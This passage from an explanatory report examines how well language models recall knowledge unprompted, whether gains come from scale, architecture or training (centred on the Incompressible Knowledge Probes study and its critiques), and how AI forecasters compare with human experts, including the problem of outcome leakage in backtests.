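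Li and colleagues tried a more specific prompt on four models, asking them to list the conditions needed to achieve the goal. This prompt should have been ideal for the car-wash question. They scored each model by how often it acted on a requirement that applied, minus how often it acted on one that didn't. The prompt changed this score by between −4.4 and +2.7 points. Across three prompts and four models, the only gain that remained statistically significant after correction was 4.1 points, when DeepSeek R1 was prompted to break the goal into steps.

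The same prompt had produced better overall results on the researchers' earlier, less carefully matched set of 500 questions. There, it raised the share that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten attempts from 51.2% to 57.8%. But all of that gain came from questions in which the hidden requirement didn't apply. On the questions in which it did apply, which the prompt was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

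Wu and colleagues report large gains from prompts that tell a model to check whether a request is feasible. However, their test contains only requests that can't work, so a prompt that made a model object to every request would also score well. Telling a model to check feasibility is also a hint, much like telling Gick and Holyoak's students that one of the stories might help.

Even a prompt that works well on its own may stop working inside a longer one. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a structured prompt called STAR on the car-wash question. With STAR alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 attempts of the larger trial. When the researchers put STAR inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the model recommended driving in none of 20 attempts with one and six of 20 with the other. The test covered only one question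 and one model, but developers often surround a useful instruction with many others.

### Why so few discoveries?

Weak unprompted recall might also limit what models can discover. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking a scientist why models, which have memorised an enormous amount of human knowledge, hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel suggested that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The blogger had joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and people just hadn't asked for them, but was less sure by 2025.

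That joke describes a failure of unprompted recall. A model might be able to explain how two medical findings are related if someone mentions both, but knowing which two to mention is much of what it takes to discover the connection.

The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), suggests that models lack anything like the background thinking in which people suddenly connect unrelated memories. They also don't keep learning from their own thoughts. The essay proposes a program that would run continuously:

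1. Pick two stored facts or concepts at random.
2. Have a model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have a second model judge whether the result is new, coherent and useful.
4. Add the good ideas to the store, so that later rounds can build on them.

The search is difficult because a million facts form about 500 billion pairs, almost all of them useless. Gwern guesses that searching in the background could take up to 20 times as much computation as a model's ordinary work. The method also needs a way to recognise good ideas. This is often easier than inventing them, but not always, since testing a possible cure may take years. The essay reports no experiment, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

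A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *LLM Daydreaming* thought it unlikely that models had produced no insights at all. The commenter preferred to ask whether a model can produce and recognise scientific insights on its own as often as human scientists do, and agreed that no model had yet done so. This question is better than Patel's because a single lucky connection would answer his but tell us little about how reliably models make such connections.

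Models have become much more capable since then, but it is hard to tell from their successes how well they recall knowledge unprompted. GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath Tier 4 show that it can solve very difficult problems. However, those problems have known answers, and each one specifies exactly what to work out.

In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have been given some of the important facts rather than recalling them unasked. Either way, "helped" doesn't specify who made the connection.

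Long computation makes such successes even harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of bringing up a crucial fact in each attempt at a problem. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of bringing it up at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In 1,000 attempts, it is over 99.9%. If the model or a person can then recognise the attempt that worked, the system can make a discovery even though the model brings up the fact in only 1% of attempts. Long chains of thought have a similar effect, since a model can try one question after another until it reaches the useful one.

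That may be good enough for a research project with a large budget, but it matters less to someone who wants one quick answer about a rope or a bridge. To test unprompted recall itself, researchers would have to give the model one short attempt without outside tools, then ask separately for each fact it left out.

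## Scale, architecture or training method as the source of the gains

OpenAI has never published enough information to show why GPT-4 recalled more than GPT-2. But other developers have since released dozens of models of known size, so researchers can look for what the better ones have in common. One argument from these models has four premises:

1. Larger models recall more rare facts.
2. Among models of the same size, newer ones do not recall more rare facts than older ones.
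3. Among models of the same size, newer ones do score higher on tests of reasoning.
4. A newer model differs from an older one of the same size mainly in its architecture, training text and training method.

If all four claims are true, better recall has come mainly from size, while better reasoning has come largely from how developers design and train their models.

### A test of increasingly obscure facts

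The main evidence on rare facts comes from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI. Li expected better methods to help small models much more with reasoning than with rare facts, because a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to store the year a town was founded.

The test has 1,400 questions, with 200 in each of seven difficulty tiers. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway. A fifth-tier question asks when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded (1810), and a seventh-tier question asks which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). Many of the harder questions ask for founding years or for the research field of a little-known computer scientist.

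Li assigned questions to tiers with six reference models, from the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third did not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six missed. A model's score is its average over the seven tiers, with wrong answers and refusals counted as zero.

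After removing 89 faulty or ambiguous questions, Li fitted a line to 93 open models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

Here N is the size in billions of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to accuracy, and each doubling adds about 4.8. Size alone explains 91% of the variance in accuracy, although Li first excluded some models that refused very often or that post-training had damaged. In the study of scholarly references by Smith and colleagues, size explained only 42%.

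Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the sample, total parameter count explains 67% of the variance in accuracy, while active parameter count explains 41%. This suggests that a model stores facts across all its parameters, including the many it doesn't use for a given token.

The contrast between 67% and 41% is somewhat misleading, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a number that varies so little can't explain much. Sturb and LawrenceC, two users of the forum LessWrong who reran the first version of Li's analysis, point this out in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026). When Li used each measure to predict the size of models left out of the fit, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. But Sturb and LawrenceC also found that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total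 parameters recalls about as much as an ordinary model of that size, and not as little as one of 37 billion.

### From 1.5 to 175 billion parameters

The line gives a rough idea of what the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would be worth:

0.159 × log₁₀(175 / 1.5) = 0.159 × 2.07 ≈ 0.33

That is a gain of 33 points, from about 27% to about 60%.

The 33-point gap is an illustration, because Li tested neither GPT-2 nor the original GPT-3. The models in the study's analysis of release dates came out in September 2023 or later, when developers were training on far more text per parameter. GPT-2's training text had no Wikipedia articles, and some of the questions are too recent for it, such as one about a university founded in 2019. Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3 had learned to answer bare questions. For these reasons, both would probably score below the line. If GPT-2 fell further below it than GPT-3, the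 real gap would be more than 33 points, and the excess would come from something other than size.

GPT-4 scored 68.6% on the test. On the line, that corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, with a 90% range from roughly 190 billion to 2 trillion. Using this estimate as evidence that size caused GPT-4's improvement would be circular, because the calculation assumes that size explains the score.

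### Recall at a fixed size

To find out whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size, Li added the release date to the formula:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

For 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, β₂ was +0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points a month. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to +0.33 points, so the data are consistent with no improvement.

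Li compared this with a prediction from the "Densing Law", which holds that the number of parameters needed to match the best models' performance halves every few months. If this held for rare facts, with a halving time of 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by 0.0129 a month, or about 15 percentage points a year. The top of the confidence interval is only about a quarter of that.

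Sturb and LawrenceC tested this result by controlling for differences between developers and between model families, excluding the reference models, excluding models in thinking mode, and changing the scoring. The result held in every version, with the trend staying within 0.4 points a month of zero.

The results differ on other tests. Li collected developers' published scores for open models and fitted them in the same way. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

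| Test | Models | Variance explained by size | Change per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's test | 93 | 91% | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 90% | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | +1.99 points |

At a fixed size, models gained about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and almost nothing on the two tests of obscure facts. Gains on MMLU, which requires both knowledge and reasoning, were in between. These results match the pattern described in the four premises.

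The exact rates are less reliable. Developers choose which scores to publish and how to run the tests, and ten models are too few to conclude much about SimpleQA. Points on different tests also aren't equivalent, because many models were already close to the top of MMLU and had less room to improve there than on GPQA Diamond.

### The case for denser models

The law that Li tested comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's capability density as

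ρ = f⁻¹(S) / N

where S is the model's score, N is its actual size, and f gives the score that a reference model of any given size would reach. The term f⁻¹(S) is therefore the size at which a reference model would match the score. A model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

The researchers trained small reference models, with 5 to 828 million parameters, to learn how loss depends on model size and the amount of training text. They then used larger, well-trained models to learn how loss relates to test scores. By combining the two relationships, they could estimate how a much larger reference model trained on a trillion tokens would score, without training it.

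They applied this to 29 open models on MMLU and four tests of logic, mathematics and programming. The first LLaMA, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024, Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached about 3. The highest density reached by any model followed

ln ρ_max = At + B

with t in days and A ≈ 0.007, which means that it doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a MiniCPM model with 2.4 billion parameters, released in February 2024, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from the previous September.

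Xiao and colleagues credit these gains largely to more and better training text. Meta trained the first LLaMA models on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned tokens. In an announcement, Tsinghua University, where several of the researchers work, also credits model architecture and training algorithms, but the paper doesn't measure how much each contributed.

Li's results conflict with the Densing Law less than they appear to. Four of the five tests in *Densing Law of LLMs* measure skills rather than knowledge, and the law describes the best models at each date, whereas Li's trend describes typical ones. Li says the result falsifies the law, but Sturb and LawrenceC reasonably object that the law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts.

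There are better reasons to doubt the doubling time. Some of the researchers work for ModelBest, which helps develop MiniCPM, and MiniCPM-3-4B is one of the densest models in the study. The researchers also trained their reference models on MiniCPM-3-4B's training text. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that test questions may have leaked into training data and that some developers optimise their models for well-known tests.

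Measuring efficiency in parameters also leaves out the compute used in training. Training a small model on ten times as much text, as in the step from 1.4 to 15 trillion tokens, takes about ten times as much compute and raises the model's density even if the method hasn't changed. So when small models become better at reasoning, part of the cause is another kind of scale: more text and compute per parameter.

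### Problems with the recall evidence

Li's way of choosing questions may exaggerate the effect of size. If a smaller reference model answered a question correctly and a larger one missed it, Li dropped the question as probably ambiguous. This removed about 15% of the candidate questions.

For example, suppose two reference models of different sizes each recall a random half of 100 facts. On average, both will recall 25 of the facts, only the larger will recall 25, only the smaller will recall 25, and neither will recall 25. If a tester drops the 25 that only the smaller model recalls, the larger scores 50 out of 75 and the smaller 25 out of 75. The larger model then appears to recall twice as many facts, although each recalls 50.

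This bias directly affects only the reference models. Another model whose recall of facts was unrelated to theirs would still answer about half of the remaining questions, whatever its size. But the bias may also affect other models, because four of the six reference models belong to the Qwen family, and models trained on similar text tend to recall similar facts. The fit barely weakened when Li predicted each model's size from all the others, but this check still leaves out the dropped questions.

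The figure of 15.9 points also depends on the design of the test. Each tier counts for one seventh of the score, or about 14 points. The first five reference models range from 0.5 billion to a trillion parameters, and each is on average 6.7 times as large as the one before. If models master one more tier with each 6.7-fold increase in size, their scores rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope Li found. Reference models spaced further apart in size would have produced a lower slope.

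Brown and colleagues also found that larger models recall more, across eight sizes of GPT-3 trained on the same number of tokens, and Kandpal and colleagues found the same in BLOOM. Neither study dropped questions in this way. The filter is unlikely to explain the lack of a date effect. The larger reference models are generally newer than the smaller ones, so dropping questions the larger ones missed should, if anything, have favoured newer models.

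Refusals can also lower a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. The older model refused to answer 15% of fifth-tier questions, and the newer one refused 85%. GPT-4o scored 65.4%, three points below GPT-4. It may have stored fewer facts than GPT-4 or declined to answer more often, and OpenAI hasn't published either model's size.

If newer models refuse more, they may recall more facts at a fixed size without scoring any higher. The scoring in the study's first version gives some evidence against this. It subtracted a point for every wrong answer, so a model that switched from guessing to refusing gained points, which can't happen under the current scoring. If caution had hidden a large improvement, scores in the first version should have risen clearly over time, but Sturb and LawrenceC found no such rise. Neither scoring rule gives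 credit for a fact that a model knows but refuses to give, so a smaller improvement could remain hidden.

The study's results should also be read with caution. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Li wrote that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, that nobody had reviewed the work, and that publishing it was premature. Sturb and LawrenceC found that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They also found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not.

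These errors greatly affected the estimates for closed models, whose sizes are secret. The first version estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. After making corrections, Sturb and LawrenceC got about 1.5 trillion, which they present as a sign that the method is unreliable rather than as a better estimate. The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Closed models therefore can't provide independent evidence for the role of size. The results for open models are more reliable because their sizes are public and others have checked the main findings.

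The argument also uses release date as a stand-in for training method, which is probably its weakest point, because a method can affect recall without its effect growing over time. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B scored about 13 points above the line, at the level predicted for a model of about 490 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, scored about 12 points below the line, at the level predicted for 18 billion. Li attributes both gaps to post-training, including Scout's strong tendency to refuse to answer.

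Since 2023, larger models have consistently recalled more, while improvements in training have not added up to a clear upward trend in recall among models of the same size. This doesn't show that training has little effect on recall. Extending the conclusion about size and training back to GPT-2 is harder, because the change in training text between GPT-2 and GPT-3 was unusually large.

### Changing one thing at a time

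Comparing released models can't fully separate the effect of size from that of compute. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and training text. The best model for answering knowledge questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for writing code. This difference remained after they adjusted for how much of each kind of material the training text contained.

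This result supports the view that knowledge depends more heavily on parameters than reasoning does, and it doesn't rely on release dates or obscure trivia. But code is only one kind of reasoning, and the result concerns the best use of a budget, so it doesn't mean that a model can learn facts from very little text or learn to program with very few parameters.

Allen-Zhu's 64 training runs, which earlier showed how badly models handle two-hop questions even with the facts in the prompt, also allow a comparison of size, architecture and text. The change in architecture was to add Canon layers, which let each token take in information directly from the three tokens before it. They increase a model's parameters by at most 0.15%. These are the MMLU scores:

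| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard transformer | With Canon layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 44.5% | 47.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 45.5% | 46.8% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 53.2% | 56.1% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 60.6% | 62.4% |

Going from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters added 16 points to the standard transformer's score while using about six times the compute. Doubling the training text added one point, and Canon layers, a change to the architecture, added 1.3 to 2.9 points. Canon layers were still valuable because an 8-billion-parameter model with them needed about 30% fewer tokens than one without them to reach the same MMLU score.

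The quality of the text also mattered. Allen-Zhu trained the models on Nemotron-CC, a web collection that Nvidia filtered and partly rewrote with language models. Nvidia had reported that models trained on it averaged 3 points higher across several tests than models of the same size trained on as many tokens from one other collection, and 7 points higher than those trained on another. With this text, careful tuning and Canon layers, Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter model matched Llama 3.1 8B after training on one fifteenth as many tokens. Better methods can thus replace a great deal of text. However, none of these tests focuses on rare facts, and a smaller collection may leave out many of the documents that contain them.

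In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) studied models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that, because of better algorithms, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months).

GPT-4 appeared 49 months after GPT-2. If the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, the methods of 2023 would have needed about one seventieth as much as those of 2019. The interval for the halving time allows a factor anywhere from about 11 to 900. Even so, Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to performance gains than better algorithms had. Their measure averages over all the text that a model predicts, so it provides little information about rare facts in particular.

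### More storage or more computation

Adding parameters to an ordinary transformer gives it more room to store facts and more computation per token. Some newer architectures change one of these without much changing the other, which helps show what each contributes.

Mixture-of-experts models add storage while keeping the computation per token low. DeepSeek extended this idea in January 2026 with Engram, a large table in which a model looks up stored information using the last few tokens. When a familiar name appears, the model can fetch information about it directly instead of assembling it over several layers.

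DeepSeek compared a 27-billion-parameter model that used Engram with a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size and computation per token. Engram raised the MMLU score by 3.4 points and the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 5.0. The larger gain on reasoning is surprising because Engram is a kind of memory. DeepSeek argues that Engram's table relieves the early layers of routine lookups, which leaves more of the network free for other work. If so, better storage can also improve reasoning, and recall and reasoning are less separate than the four premises suggest.

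Looped models do the opposite, adding computation without adding parameters. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained looped models on ordinary text and reported that those with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched models of up to 12 billion on many tests. In experiments with invented facts, looping didn't increase the number of bits stored per parameter, but it helped models combine and use the facts. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that a second pass lets small models answer two-hop questions they otherwise fail to answer.

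Architecture also matters when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu also trained several linear models, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token. They matched or beat transformers on average across the standard tests, but they could not reliably find a birth year stated in a 500-token passage, a task transformers did much better.

### Data, post-training and time to think

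"Training method" covers several things that affect recall and reasoning differently. The training text limits recall, because a model of any size can give an obscure founding year only if the text contains or implies it.

Li's results also agree with those of Maekawa and colleagues, who found that a fact's frequency seems to matter more than its subject's fame. People often mention a famous bridge, for example, but rarely say when it opened. For subjects with at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia linking to them, models answered 73% of the questions that asked for a name but 47% of those that asked for a year. For the most obscure subjects, the figures were 30% and 26%.

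Questions about the year a bridge opened were among the hardest in the test. Models answered them correctly 22 percentage points less often than the bridges' prominence would predict. They did 20 points better than expected on the founding years of academic journals, perhaps because journal citations often include publication dates.

Post-training strongly affects whether a model gives an answer at all, as the comparison of the two Falcon models showed. When GPT-4.1 failed to answer one of the harder questions correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than refusing 98–99% of the time. The small versions of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer in only 3–4% of such cases and refused in the rest.

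Post-training can do much more for reasoning, but it isn't the only source of improvement at a fixed size. Xiao and colleagues tested only models without post-training, and the best of these still became much more capable for their size between 2023 and 2024. Those gains came from pretraining, although some developers had begun to include practice questions and answers in the pretraining data.

Computation at answer time affects factual recall and multi-step reasoning very differently. Li compared 30 pairs of models with thinking on and off and found that thinking raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, about the gain the fitted line predicts from 40% more parameters. The results varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 62.1% to 70.2%, equivalent to roughly tripling its size, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 11 points, probably because it refused more often.

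Thinking helped most on questions of medium difficulty and gave no benefit in the seventh tier. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that thinking mostly recovers facts a model has already stored. They found larger gains, probably because the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts in their test. Gains on reasoning tasks can be larger still, such as Llama 3.1 8B's 67-point gain on GSM8K.

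## What recall and reasoning contribute to forecasting events

The reader who complained about GPT-4 in 2023 argued that forecasting depends on thinking of relevant facts unprompted, but it also involves other steps. To estimate how likely the council is to close the Tarn Lane bridge within five years, a forecaster might start from a base rate, which is how often similar bridges close in five years. They would then recall background about this bridge, such as its age, look for recent news, weigh all of this together and state a probability.

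For example, if 4% of similar bridges close within five years, the odds of closure are 4 to 96. The forecaster then reads that the bridge has failed an inspection. If such failures are six times as common among bridges that close within five years as among those that stay open, the odds become 24 to 96, a probability of 20%.

A model can make a mistake at any of these steps, and if the inspection took place after its training, it can't have stored the result. A forecasting score depends on all of these steps, so a better score shows that a model forecasts better but not which of its abilities improved.

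### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is the usual benchmark for a forecaster with no information.

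Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will average a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who says 100% will average 0.30. Without better information, nobody can expect to score below 0.21 on such questions. On events with a 5% chance, saying 5% every time gives an average of 0.0475. Forecasters can therefore get low scores on unlikely events without much skill, so scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable.

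Researchers also judge forecasts by their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a probability of, say, 10% happen about 10% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a papal election to show why calibration alone is a poor guide. Someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about the candidates. Someone who gives five favourites 10% each, including the eventual winner, and everyone else 0.5% is less well calibrated, because 20% of the favourites win instead of 10%. The second forecast is clearly more useful, but its Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

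### When recall passes for prediction

Waiting for events to happen takes months or years, so researchers often run backtests, which ask a model about past events that should be too recent for its training text to cover. Information about the outcome can still reach the model, a problem called leakage. A model that has read who won an election can "predict" the winner by recalling it. Leakage could also make model size look more useful for forecasting than it is, because larger models recall more of what they have read.

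Developers' dates for the end of a model's training text are only approximate. GPT-4o's official date is October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ended in November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. That answer may have been a guess, since press reports in October had already discussed a November visit, so the researchers don't treat it as proof that the training text included later events.

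Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) is a review of 11 analyses by Metaculus, which runs a forecasting website and tournaments, and of about 80 outside sources. It cites an experiment in which this instruction left a 52% gap in Brier score between pretending not to know and actually not knowing.

Search engines can leak outcomes too. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated January through September of that year. One page had a January date but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Even old pages can leak information, because the software that ranks them has learned from later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the COVID-19 pandemic prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology,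 which became famous only later.

Sometimes a model can work out the answer just from knowing that it is taking a backtest, a test on questions whose outcomes are already known. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester asks a model the same question in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found similar problems in at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another.

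Questions written from news reports have a different weakness. They can hint at their own answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On yes-or-no questions from the same dataset, even weak classifiers could exceed 80% accuracy by using such clues.

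A small amount of leakage can decide a close comparison. In 2024, Phan and colleagues claimed that a language model had beaten the human crowd on 177 past questions, with an average score of 0.0934 against 0.0952 (lower is better). If the model would otherwise have scored about 0.1 per question, knowing four of the outcomes in advance would have lowered its average by about 0.002, more than its lead. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the result did not hold up on other questions.

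The safest design is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, record the forecasts and wait for the outcomes. If testers must use past events, Paleka and colleagues recommend using only those from after the model's release, or at least several months after its stated cutoff. Testers should also use only questions whose answers would be known by now, whatever the outcome. Saving news articles on the day a question opens prevents later edits from revealing the outcome.

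When a model is tested on questions about events that haven't happened yet, it can't have seen the outcomes, but it can still copy human forecasts. If it finds the current price on a prediction market, for example, it can match the crowd by repeating that price. To measure the model's own contribution, testers have to hide the human forecasts or score the model on how much it improves on them.

### From GPT-4 to o3

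In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) avoided leakage by entering GPT-4 in a live Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023. They told it to act as an expert forecaster and consider base rates, and gave it each question with Metaculus's background. It forecast 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon.

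GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the median of the human forecasters. The human median was closer to the truth on 18 of the 23 questions. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is not significantly different from GPT-4's score. But with so few questions, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4's score runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.28, so its forecasts may still have been better than chance.

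GPT-4's knowledge was nearly two years out of date and it had no search engine, while the human forecasters could read that morning's news. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 reasoned badly about the future, either.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) summarises two larger tests that followed. Halawi and colleagues tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on about 900 questions. It scored around 0.20 (lower is better), which beat always saying 50% but was worse than the human crowd's 0.149. Karger and colleagues then created ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of questions about events that haven't happened yet. In its early rankings, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, came first, followed by members of the public, who did better than every model.

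Lu tested 12 models on 334 Metaculus questions from the third quarter of 2024. Every model received the same 30 short summaries of news articles for each question, so differences in access to news can't explain differences in their scores. Each score below is for the median of five forecasts per question:

| Model | Stated end of training text | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | September 2023 | 0.274 |
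| GPT-4o | September 2023 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4.1 | May 2024 | 0.154 |
| o3 | May 2024 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | June 2024 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2024 | 0.192 |
| DeepSeek V3 | July 2024 | 0.180 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 0.195 |

Lu collected the news for these questions afterwards, so information about the outcomes could have leaked into it. Most scores were similar on another 130 questions, which used news saved on the day each question opened. On these, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.158, so leakage probably didn't inflate their earlier results by much.

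o3's mean Brier score was 0.135, slightly better than the experts' mean of 0.157. Lu concludes that o3 was far behind the experts, but this compares o3's mean with the experts' median, which was 0.0225. A median Brier score can be much lower than the mean. Someone who says 85% on ten questions and is right about eight of them has a median score of 0.0225 and a mean of about 0.16. The experts answered only 157 questions, which may have been harder than the full set, so these figures don't show who was better.

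### Level with the best forecasters

Metaculus provides a cleaner comparison. In each tournament, it matches a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, against a team of the best automated forecasters, or bots. The questions are live, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
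|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not given (p = 0.935) |

The first four tournaments show no improvement by the bots relative to the Pros, but by spring 2026 most of the gap had closed. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot that spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did in the summer. There are too few questions to tell which team is now better. The spring result is compatible with equality, but also with a modest lead for either team.

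Results on ForecastBench support the same conclusion. In October 2025, superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.081, and GPT-4.5, the best model, scored 0.101. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

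ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions come from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and answering them often depends on finding a base rate. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgement about unusual events. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time in July.

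The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It estimates statistically how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, a superforecasting firm, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline has not been updated. The firm has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation and plans a new round of human forecasts.

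Another problem with the market questions is that entrants receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with a forecaster that simply repeats that price. Of the entrants with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price. None, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, did reliably better after Dominus corrected for the large number of tests. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the market's knowledge more than the model's.

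On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Cup had hundreds of entrants. A few weeks earlier, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had described such results as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head competitions. Its writer works with Preseen, one of the firms whose system had done well, so this caution was not self-serving.

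Winning a tournament also takes luck, because the answers to many questions depend on the same event. Suppose ten questions all depend on an election that either side could win. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who puts 100% on one side scores either 0 or 1, which is much worse on average, but half of all gamblers will finish ahead of every honest forecaster. Luck also affects profits on prediction markets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but people hear about that result because it is exceptional.

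The comparisons so far mostly concern whether an event will happen. Conditional questions instead ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Most planning decisions depend on these questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse. Experts told the blog that models had probably improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

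### News and stored knowledge

Forecasting systems depend heavily on recent information. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test of AIA Forecaster, whose Brier score was 3.6 times as high without search. With search, it scored about 0.10 on 64 live market questions. If the comparison used the same questions, the score without search would be about 0.36, much worse than saying 50% every time. A score that bad would mean the model was confident in outdated or mistaken beliefs rather than merely lacking information.

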